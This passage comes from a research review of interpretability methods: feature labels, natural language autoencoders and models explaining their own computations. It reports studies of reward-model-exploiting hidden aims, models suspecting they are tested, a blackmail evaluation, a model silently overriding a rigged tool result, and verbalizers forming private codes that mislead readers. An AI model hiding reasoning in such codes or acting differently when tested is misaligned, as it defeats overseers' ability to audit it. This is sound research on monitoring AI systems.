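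He and colleagues trained a model to write labels, rewarding labels that another model could use to write texts that activate the feature. They report generative accuracy, the share of the texts written from a label that activate the feature. *SAGE* (2025) also uses this measure, and counts a text as a success if it reaches half of the highest activation in the original examples. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the trained model's labels scored 46 and 55 per cent, compared with 21 and 28 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 39 and 49 per cent for labels by GPT-5. However, generative accuracy doesn't penalise narrow labels. A label that names one reliable trigger can score perfectly even if the feature also responds to many other things.

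*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, in order to catch labels that are too broad. For the tennis feature, these might be sentences from football reports. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its harder examples from texts that activate a similar feature.

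Sometimes a label fails because the feature itself is irregular. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, without using any label. They studied 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, since people who didn't know which texts were which judged 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples.

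One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. An accurate label would then have to list the exceptions, which takes more than a few words. Larger dictionaries have more specific features, but Tian and colleagues found that the features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average.

### Many features with one label

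Even a true label may not be enough to identify the feature it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and they labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". According to their notes, some of these 101 were active in algebra, some were active in several languages, and some predicted words such as "are" and "were".

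Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and a label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits leave about seven features to choose from. Naming the model and the layer removes some of this ambiguity. An ambiguous label can still be true, but "the model used a feature for plural nouns" could describe many different computations.

Detection can't reveal the problem, because the same label may predict the activity of many features well. McCann proposes testing whether a model can use a label to pick between two texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. If "plural nouns" fits both texts, the model will pick the right one about half the time.

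A high label score also doesn't show that a feature matters to the network. McCann cites research by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders got similar label scores on trained networks and on networks with random parameters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found random baselines competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four measures.

### Running part of a model from its labels

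If labels captured everything important about when features are active, someone with only the labels could work out the activations and use them to run that part of the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), of EleutherAI, tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

Paulo and Belrose chose the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, to imitate it. An automatic system wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. They then gave Llama 3 8B each label with a piece of text, and it predicted how active the feature would be on the last token. For each text, they kept the 32 highest predictions and used them in place of the real activations. This took 327 million predictions for 10,000 pieces of text.

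Llama predicted far too much activity, so the researchers rescaled each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations. They then measured the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token, and compared it with Pythia's loss at earlier points in training.

| What replaced the MLP | Training at which Pythia had a similar loss |
|---|---|
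| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from labels | 10–15% |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | About the same as with labels |
| Predictions from labels without rescaling | Barely any |

So using the 32,768 sentences was hardly better than assuming that every feature was inactive. Even this result depended on the rescaling, which uses measurements of the real network that the labels don't contain. The labels beat the zero baseline when Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to match the real activations on the test texts themselves, but someone with only the labels wouldn't have those activations. An autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

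Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the labels correctly predict to be inactive, and it was around 80 per cent. With 32,768 features, that means about 6,500 false alarms for every 32 active features. At 99 per cent there would still be more than 300. Reducing them to 32 would require a specificity of 99.9 per cent, roughly that of the tennis label. Rescaling removed many false alarms, but it also removed many correct predictions.

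The researchers recommend making labels more specific by contrasting very similar features, but they didn't test this. They found that labels with higher detection scores were more specific and missed fewer activations. Replacing random features did more damage than setting them to zero, but the damage was smaller when the replaced features were those whose labels scored best. This suggests that more specific labels might help, but features with good labels may simply be easier to describe, in which case rewriting the other labels might not help much.

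The experiment also can't show whether prediction errors come from the labels or from the model interpreting them. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might predict activations better from the same sentences.

### Building an account from several labels

When researchers explain one answer, they have already measured which features are active, so the labels don't need to predict that. But each label has to fit the prompt. If the tennis feature is labeled "reports of sports matches" and is active on an article about rackets, an account that uses the label is false. A label's recall is the fraction of the inputs activating its feature that the label fits. Precision matters when a reader uses the account to predict what the model will do with other prompts.

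If an account names n features and each label independently fits with probability p, the chance that they all fit is pⁿ.

| Chance that each label fits | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 64% | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The last row uses the average recall of 0.64 from the study of language-specific features. That figure is probably too low for attribution graphs, because their most influential features tend to be strongly active and labels fit strong activations best.

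However, errors are unlikely to be independent. One model often writes all the labels from the same kind of sample, so their errors probably tend to coincide. If five labels each fit 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all five fit ranges from 50 per cent, if no two are ever wrong together, to 90 per cent, if they are always wrong together. The average is half a wrong label per account in every case. When errors coincide, more accounts are entirely right, but the wrong ones contain several errors that may agree with each other, which makes them harder to notice.

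Redundant features can make a description more reliable. Suppose three features support the same step, such as recognising preeclampsia, and the writer describes the step using the meaning given by at least two of their labels. If each label is right 90 per cent of the time, the description is right 97 per cent of the time when the errors are independent, but only 90 per cent, the same as a single label, when the labels are always wrong together.

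Huang and colleagues' results suggest some caution about pooling neurons with similar labels. They trained a simple classifier to combine such neurons and compared its output with what the label predicted. With 16 neurons, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, up from 0.56 for single neurons without a classifier. But with 16 random neurons it was 0.69, so most of the gain didn't come from the labels. Merging features that share a label into one step can also hide differences between them. For example, of several features labeled "plural nouns", one may detect plurals while another predicts "are".

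The connections between features are another source of error, because most labels describe what activates a feature and not what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Full stops" is a correct label in both cases, but explaining the computation requires knowing which it is. Huang and colleagues tested whether labels identify neurons that affect the output, for instance by copying neurons' values from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones.

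Errors in labels can also spread to later steps. The automatic annotator by Patel and colleagues uses the labels to group features, so a wrong label may put a feature in the wrong group. Arora and colleagues instead group features by what influences them and what they influence, and only then have a model describe each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse). Adjusting these groups changed the model's behaviour.

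A model may also be able to describe several features together without joining separate labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a label from a feature's direction alone, without example texts. Given several directions at once, the model wrote a description that combined their meanings. But even for single features, their largest model's labels matched Neuronpedia's for only 56 per cent of a broad sample at an early layer and about a quarter at a late one. Neuronpedia's labels are themselves an imperfect standard, as the Dart example shows.

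## Turning an activation into a paragraph and back

Most labels describe a single feature, so describing a whole activation means combining many labels, along with their errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces a single text for the whole activation and needs no dictionary of features. One model, the verbalizer, writes the text, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from it.

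### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model, the model whose activations researchers want to explain. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, researchers insert the activation instead of the numbers that would normally represent a token. The verbalizer then generates text as usual. The reconstructor contains only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the text, and a learned linear formula converts its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

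Let h be the activation, z the verbalizer's text and R(z) the activation that the reconstructor rebuilds. Training minimises

L = the average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares L with the error from always guessing the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length, so the text only has to convey its direction.

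This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a token. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as FVE rose.

The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five things a language model would most need to consider to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. But Opus had access only to the passages, not the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to reproduce Opus's guesses about what the target might be computing. The researchers acknowledge that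 this introduces unknown biases.

The two models then train together. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write texts that give a smaller error. The reconstructor trains on the same texts. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text in ordinary English. FVE rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

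The verbalizer could also have got a good score by copying the input passage. It sometimes quotes sentences, but it can't reproduce the whole passage because its text is limited to under 500 tokens and the passages are longer.

### How many bits the text carries

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. Others have had similar results. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B went from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 training steps. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* reports 0.752 for a smaller Qwen model, measured on training data.

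A Gemma activation has 5,376 numbers. If they were independent and Gaussian with equal variance, encoding each would take ½ log₂(1/0.29) ≈ 0.89 bits by the rate-distortion formula, or about 4,800 bits in total. At four characters a token, 500 tokens of English come to 2,000 characters, which carry 1,200 to 2,600 bits by Shannon's estimates.

The texts are usually much shorter than that. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers released for Gemma and other open models write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150. In ordinary prose, 130 tokens carry roughly 310 to 680 bits. Explanations from an NLA are choppier and may carry more per character, but even 150 tokens chosen freely from Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 could hold at most 2,700 bits.

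If the released verbalizer is the one that reached 0.71, its text can't supply 4,800 bits, so the assumption about the activations must be wrong. They have a lot of structure that makes them easier to describe. A small share of the directions may contain most of the variance. For example, if 400 directions had 90 per cent of it, an FVE of 0.71 would take only about 450 bits. Activations may also fall into recognisable kinds. Once the text mentions a recipe, the reconstructor can fill in much of what activations for recipes have in common, because it is a copy of most of the target model.

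Much of the structure seems to come from the last few words of the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage and no explanation, and it still reached an FVE of 0.64. By the Gaussian formula this would take about 3,000 bits, but 12 tokens hold at most about 210 bits. A text could therefore get a fairly high FVE just by indicating the last few words, without mentioning anything the model had inferred from them.

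But NLAs do convey more than the input. Torrielli and colleagues tested the released verbalizers on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. At some positions, the text was identical for all the models and contained none of the secret words. The explanations there named the model's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 per cent, so the verbalizers must have got the word from the activation.

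### Cutting the text to two or three sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by changing the explanations and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or reordering their points lowered FVE only slightly. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, and the loss may have grown later in training. The researchers expected this because a summary removes information.

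This is the most direct evidence that a few sentences are too short to convey what a longer text conveys about an activation. An unfamiliar style probably isn't the main cause of the loss, since paraphrases and French translations are unfamiliar too. But the test probably overstates how much has to be lost, because the reconstructor had learned from full-length explanations. A verbalizer and reconstructor trained with only two or three sentences might make better use of them.

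FVE also fell substantially when the researchers had a model rewrite the explanations to be coherent, which included removing contradictory claims. This may be because contradictory guesses help the reconstructor. If an explanation mentions both a Korean king and a Korean minister, and the passage named neither, the two together may still point to the right area of history. The rewritten explanations are easier for a person to read but contain less of the information the reconstructor was using.

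*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports scores from similar tests on the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B. These scores measure how similar the original and rebuilt activations are in direction, rather than FVE. A score of 0 is no better than a match with an unrelated activation, and 1 is a perfect match. The unchanged explanations scored 0.84.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
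|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Function words (such as "the" and "of") masked | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

These results suggest that a telegram-like text would do nearly as well as full sentences, but a jumble of the same words would not. Very short labels may do even worse. When Neuronpedia gave the reconstructor existing labels for single features, its output almost always bore little resemblance to the feature's direction. However, Neuronpedia's staff suspect the test is flawed, because the reconstructor has learned to produce whole activations, not single features.

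### Correct themes and invented details

To study confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model pick out the claims it could check against the passage. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Even the false claims usually had some connection to the passage.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the explanations for several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and trust single details less. This is sensible, but the explanations aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same verbalizer and similar activations. An error could recur too.

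The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Dingeto reports a false-claim rate of 75 per cent for randomly sampled explanations, which fell only to 69 per cent when a judge picked the most truthful of five explanations.

One reason the details are so unreliable may be that a single activation often doesn't contain them. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read facts directly from the Qwen activations. After correction for guessing, the classifiers recovered specific facts only about 6 per cent of the time and the general topic about 18 per cent. But the instructions for the warm-start summaries encouraged specific examples from the text, so the verbalizer probably learned to supply details whether or not the activation contained any.

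Training also does little to discourage these inventions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, the reconstruction got worse on average when they removed a true claim than when they removed a false one, and worse when they removed a false but relevant claim than an irrelevant one. But the effects varied so much that the reconstructor is only a weak test of any particular claim.

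Dingeto instead replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The score fell by more than 0.05 for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. This is a lower limit, because the test often missed topics that the activation was known to contain. Still, an explanation can get a high score while most of its details contribute almost nothing to that score.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

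Because FVE only compares lists of numbers, a false sentence can improve it. Dingeto trained small networks on stories built from a template, which made every claim checkable. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words as part of a private code the two models had developed.

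Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A separate reconstructor, which had never seen the verbalizer's texts, made little use of the coded words. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose these codes, because a good paraphrase would keep the market and the mirror. But the released Qwen verbalizer probably uses few such codes, since changing specific claims in its texts rarely affected the score.

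*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. When the false account described a different conversation, the reconstructor favoured the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the accounts differed by a single claim, it favoured the true one in 60 per cent of 35 cases, which isn't clearly better than guessing. The verbalizer isn't trained to rule out close alternatives, so Denamganaï proposes adding this to its training objective.

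In the second test, Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the true account and edited one claim to make the false one. This is a weakness because, if the original claim was already a confabulation, the reconstructor had to choose between two false accounts. The real gap between the two tasks may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more general objection, distinguishing the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. Suppose an explanation contains words such as "sorry" and a claim that the model has decided to soften bad news. If those words are enough to rebuild the activation, the claim could be false or missing without affecting the score.

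They interpret the results of deleting claims the same way. The effect of deleting a false claim depends on whether the claim is close to the subject of the passage. They argue that this shouldn't matter if the reconstructor is responding to truth, so the result suggests that it responds to how close the words bring it to the right activation. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

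Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their case studies with methods other than reconstruction, which they don't treat as proof. In one case study, Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts. This is much better evidence than a high FVE because it concerns what the model did next.

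Šekrst and Geld reply that such experiments show only that the edited words point to a state that affects the output, not that the text describes the state's role correctly. This matters most for claims about what a model believes. Anthropic reports that on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, NLA explanations indicated awareness of being tested, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that only tracked how artificial the prompts looked would give the same results.

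Šekrst and Geld are right that reconstruction alone can't establish such a belief. But they go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to the characterising part. They accept elsewhere that these words can affect the reconstruction, though not because they are true. They recommend listing the two kinds of claim separately, testing a sample of the characterising claims by intervening in the model, and publishing the rate of false claims. As an easy first check, they suggest editing a claim. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives that claim no support.

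NLAs can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses. In one experiment, AI agents had to find the hidden aim of the model trained to exploit reward models' biases. With an NLA but without the training data, they succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, but agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers had planted the aim, so they could check the agents' answers without trusting the NLA's explanations.

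A high FVE doesn't show that the text covers whatever determines the model's behaviour, because an important direction may vary too little to affect the score much. Of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five tests of how informative the explanations were. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but ranking NLAs by FVE alone would be a mistake.

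### What a single activation can't show

Even a perfect account of one activation would describe a moment in the computation, not the method that led to it. If an explanation mentioned 95 just before a model answered 36+59, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had carried a 1 or had combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently can't reveal the algorithms a model uses or how it combines information across layers.

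Explanations from several positions may suggest a mechanism. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used this earlier answer. An attribution graph, which gives evidence about what influenced what, supported this and showed that the model had attended to both answers, but more strongly to its own.

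Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's explanations could reveal what caused a model's mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. They removed the last mark to find out whether it had caused the model's mistake. Training an NLA beyond the first 100 steps didn't make its explanations better at distinguishing mistakes caused by the mark from other mistakes, and neither did changing its design. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

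The choice of layer also limits what an explanation can include. In the model with the hidden aim, NLA explanations from a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those from about two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who read only the later layer's explanations would miss the connection between the biases, even if every sentence were true.

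An activation may contain information that is hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe, although other methods can detect it. They regard this as speculative and don't know how much it limits NLAs. In one set of template stories, Dingeto found that classifiers could read certain details from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. A better verbalizer might have conveyed these details, so the gap doesn't prove that words can't express them.

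### Making the explanations more accurate

Bazzani and Mossing tried several changes on Qwen3-8B. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of activations from earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, they used a language model to check claims, rewarding those it could confirm and penalising those it could show to be false. Together, the changes improved results on most of their tests. The final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but it also made the NLA worse at reporting concepts they had added to the activations.

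In an earlier experiment that penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme's effort to raise awareness, the ordinary NLA's explanation mentioned Korean cultural lunches and named two American universities, while the other NLA's explanation described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The vague version contains fewer errors mainly because it makes fewer specific claims. Training therefore has to reward detail as well as truth, or the verbalizer can do well by leaving out most of what a reader wants to know.

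Longer training didn't always help either. Scores on all the tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem or to indicate when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced this information with details that were more useful for rebuilding the activation. Stopping training earlier would be better for finding out the method, despite the lower FVE.

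Their results also include good evidence that NLAs can reveal information that is hard to get by asking the model. They had Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, it was more accurate reading NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than reading the original text. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage may not extend to more capable models.

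Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the verbalizer. During training, extra tasks reward the target for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the template stories, new verbalizers stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, about 44 to 46 per cent of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with about 6 per cent without the change.

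Simple classifiers worked better than the verbalizer in Pythia. They separated its true claims from its false ones quite reliably, even when Dingeto chose false claims that hardly lowered the reconstruction score. But the method protects only facts that someone has chosen in advance, and most of the benefit disappears within a few hundred steps if further training omits the extra tasks. It also shows only that an activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it.

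### Which positions to explain

Every token position needs its own explanation. At 500 tokens each, the explanations for a 10,000-token transcript would total five million tokens, too many to read in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run NLAs on every token of a longer transcript.

Torrielli and colleagues studied which positions are worth explaining. They generated 4.7 million explanations, covering every position in transcripts from four datasets, and had a language model judge whether each explanation was about the problem an auditor would be looking for. They then trained a simple program to choose positions using only the conversation's structure, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or to the markers between messages. This usually worked better than choosing positions using measurements from inside the model.

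Each figure in the table is the success rate from explaining 5 per cent of the positions, as a percentage of the rate from explaining all of them. A search succeeds if it produces at least one relevant explanation, or at least three under the stricter rule.

| What the auditor is looking for | Chosen by structure | Chosen at random | Chosen by structure, three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
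| Attempts to extract an access code | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| A secret word | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |

On the fourth dataset, of honest and lying answers, choosing positions by structure scored 81.3 per cent. The evidence of lying was more spread out, so a small set of positions was less likely to include it. The perfect scores for access codes aren't impressive, because most explanations in that dataset were relevant wherever they came from.

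For most of these problems, an auditor can skip 95 per cent of the positions and still usually find a relevant explanation. But the program learned from short transcripts, with median lengths from 74 to 264 tokens, in which the problem tended to appear in the same part of the conversation. It might do worse where the location varies. The judge assessed whether an explanation was relevant but didn't check whether it was true. An auditor who follows the advice to look for recurring claims needs several relevant explanations, and for secret words the stricter rule cut the success rate to little more than half.

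If the explanations at the chosen positions don't mention something, that is only weak evidence that it was absent from the model's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail. In some transcripts the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but reading the explanations of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response revealed this suspicion less often than reading the response itself. Even tokens next to the written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it.

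## Asking a narrower question to make a short answer true

A natural language autoencoder produces text for rebuilding an activation, so the text may leave out what a reader wants to know. Someone who wants to find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested could ask only about that. The answer would then have much less to cover, though the network is no simpler.

### Counting errors only on what someone asked

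In rate-distortion theory, the number of bits a description needs depends on what counts as an error. If the reader wants only the answer to a single question, the error is 0 when the reader gets the right answer and 1 otherwise, so leaving out everything else adds no error. Narrowing the question differs from Rao's local explanations, which narrow the range of inputs rather than what counts as an error.

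For example, a model picks option A on a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: A". A full reply to "How did the model answer?" would have to describe the whole computation. "Would the answer change without the hint?" has only two possible replies, so one bit can settle it. If the answer would change for a share p of such prompts, the reply takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

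The entropy of the reply, H(p), is 1 bit when p is a half and 0.47 bits when p is a tenth. A reader who can accept wrong replies in a fraction D of cases needs only H(p) − H(D) bits, as long as D is smaller than both p and 1 − p. Anyone who can run the model can check the reply by deleting the hint and running the model again.

The reply can be this short partly because the question already contains a lot of information, including that there was a hint. A true reply can still mislead. If the model would have chosen A anyway, the right reply is "no", but the hint may have made the model more confident or served as a backup. The reply therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the hint, though a reader may take it that way.

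### Why 95 rather than 94, or rather than 85

"Why" questions can be narrower than they look. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that many of them mean "why this rather than that?" He called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For instance, someone might ask why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. "Because Jones had syphilis" is a good answer if Smith never had it, but not if both had it. It can be a good answer even though most people with syphilis don't develop paresis.

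Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to AI research along with much of the psychology of explanation. Miller concluded that people who ask for an explanation usually have a contrasting case in mind, often without stating it, and that they expect a few selected causes rather than all of them. Having a contrasting case should make explanations easier to produce, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the two cases.

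The sum 36+59 illustrates how the causes that belong in an explanation depend on the foil. Suppose three groups of features add the following invented amounts to the scores of three possible answers.

| What the features represent | 95 | 94 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is a number | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The last digit is 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The total is near 92 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 13 | 10 | 10 |

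The network scores 95 higher than 94 because of the last digit, and higher than 85 because of the estimate. The features for "a number" contribute more than either, but they raise all three scores equally, so they belong in neither explanation. The last-digit features supply only 23 per cent of the score for 95 but account for its entire lead over 94. A short answer can therefore fully explain the difference between two scores while covering only a small part of the computation.

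The second contrast also separates the two methods. Someone adding in columns would get 85 if they forgot to carry, so their reason for answering 95 rather than 85 is "I carried the 1". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the published graph suggests that the reason is its estimate of the sum. The contrast with 94 is less useful for telling the methods apart, because both work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9.

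### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Most models are poor at answering even narrow questions about their own computations, but training helps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of input activates a given feature?
- How would the output change if a researcher replaced one internal activation? For example, the prompt might be "Paris is the capital of", and the replacement might come from a prompt about Rome.
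- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint at the end?

For the second and third kinds of question, the researchers got the right answers by making the change and recording what the model did. For the first, they used labels from Neuronpedia. They trained a separate copy of a model for each kind of question and tested it on new cases. The table shows how often the replies about Qwen3-8B were exactly right about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

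| Model answering questions about Qwen3-8B | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent. It therefore mostly denied that the hint mattered, and many of those denials were false.

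Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. But their results for features suggest that resembling the target model matters more than being the target model. A language model scored how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. However, Llama 3 8B, an older relative, scored 77.0. The researchers suggest that a model does well when its activations resemble the target's. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites earlier research on a different task that also attributed most of the advantage to similarity.

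Qwen may have had a simpler advantage with hints. To predict what it would have answered without the hint, it only has to ignore the hint and answer the question, and its own answer is a better guess than Llama's. The reply would then be true even if the model had no access to how it reached its first answer. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hint mattered.

The training generalised fairly well within each kind of question. On features it had never seen, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, compared with 58.5 for copying the label of the most similar training feature. It reached 71 per cent of its final score with only 0.8 per cent of the training features. When the researchers gave it whole activations instead of single features, its descriptions predicted activity with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the copied labels. These experiments don't test whether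 learning one kind of question helps with another. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves transfer between different formats of question about a model's own behaviour, but it makes no claim about privileged access.

The feature scores also depend on imperfect labels. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed 43.5 per cent of the failures to poor labels and only 27 per cent to the trained model. Questions about hints and replaced activations don't have this problem, because an experiment determines the right answer.

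Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations might describe an earlier version. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for letting that behaviour drift. Some drift remained, and where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new one 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments and 63 per cent for refusals. Changes to activations that shifted the model's answers also tended to shift its explanations the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on some of the same computation as the answers. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current one, and the correlation fell to 0.53.

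Correct self-reports don't always have this connection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training can teach a model to report an internal state without relying on that state. Altering the state during training fixed this, because only reports that depended on the state were then correct. A model may also report correctly by recalling a fact about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers gave models random preferences and then asked how heavily they weighed each attribute of a choice. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and real weights from about 0.5 to 0.75, but the models may have been retrieving stored knowledge of their preferences rather than observing a decision.

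### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs from copies of the target model. A prompt to the oracle contains placeholders followed by a question, such as whether a review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activations at the placeholders, scaled to match the size of the activations already there. The oracle's reply depends on the question, whereas an NLA gives the same text whatever the reader wants to know.

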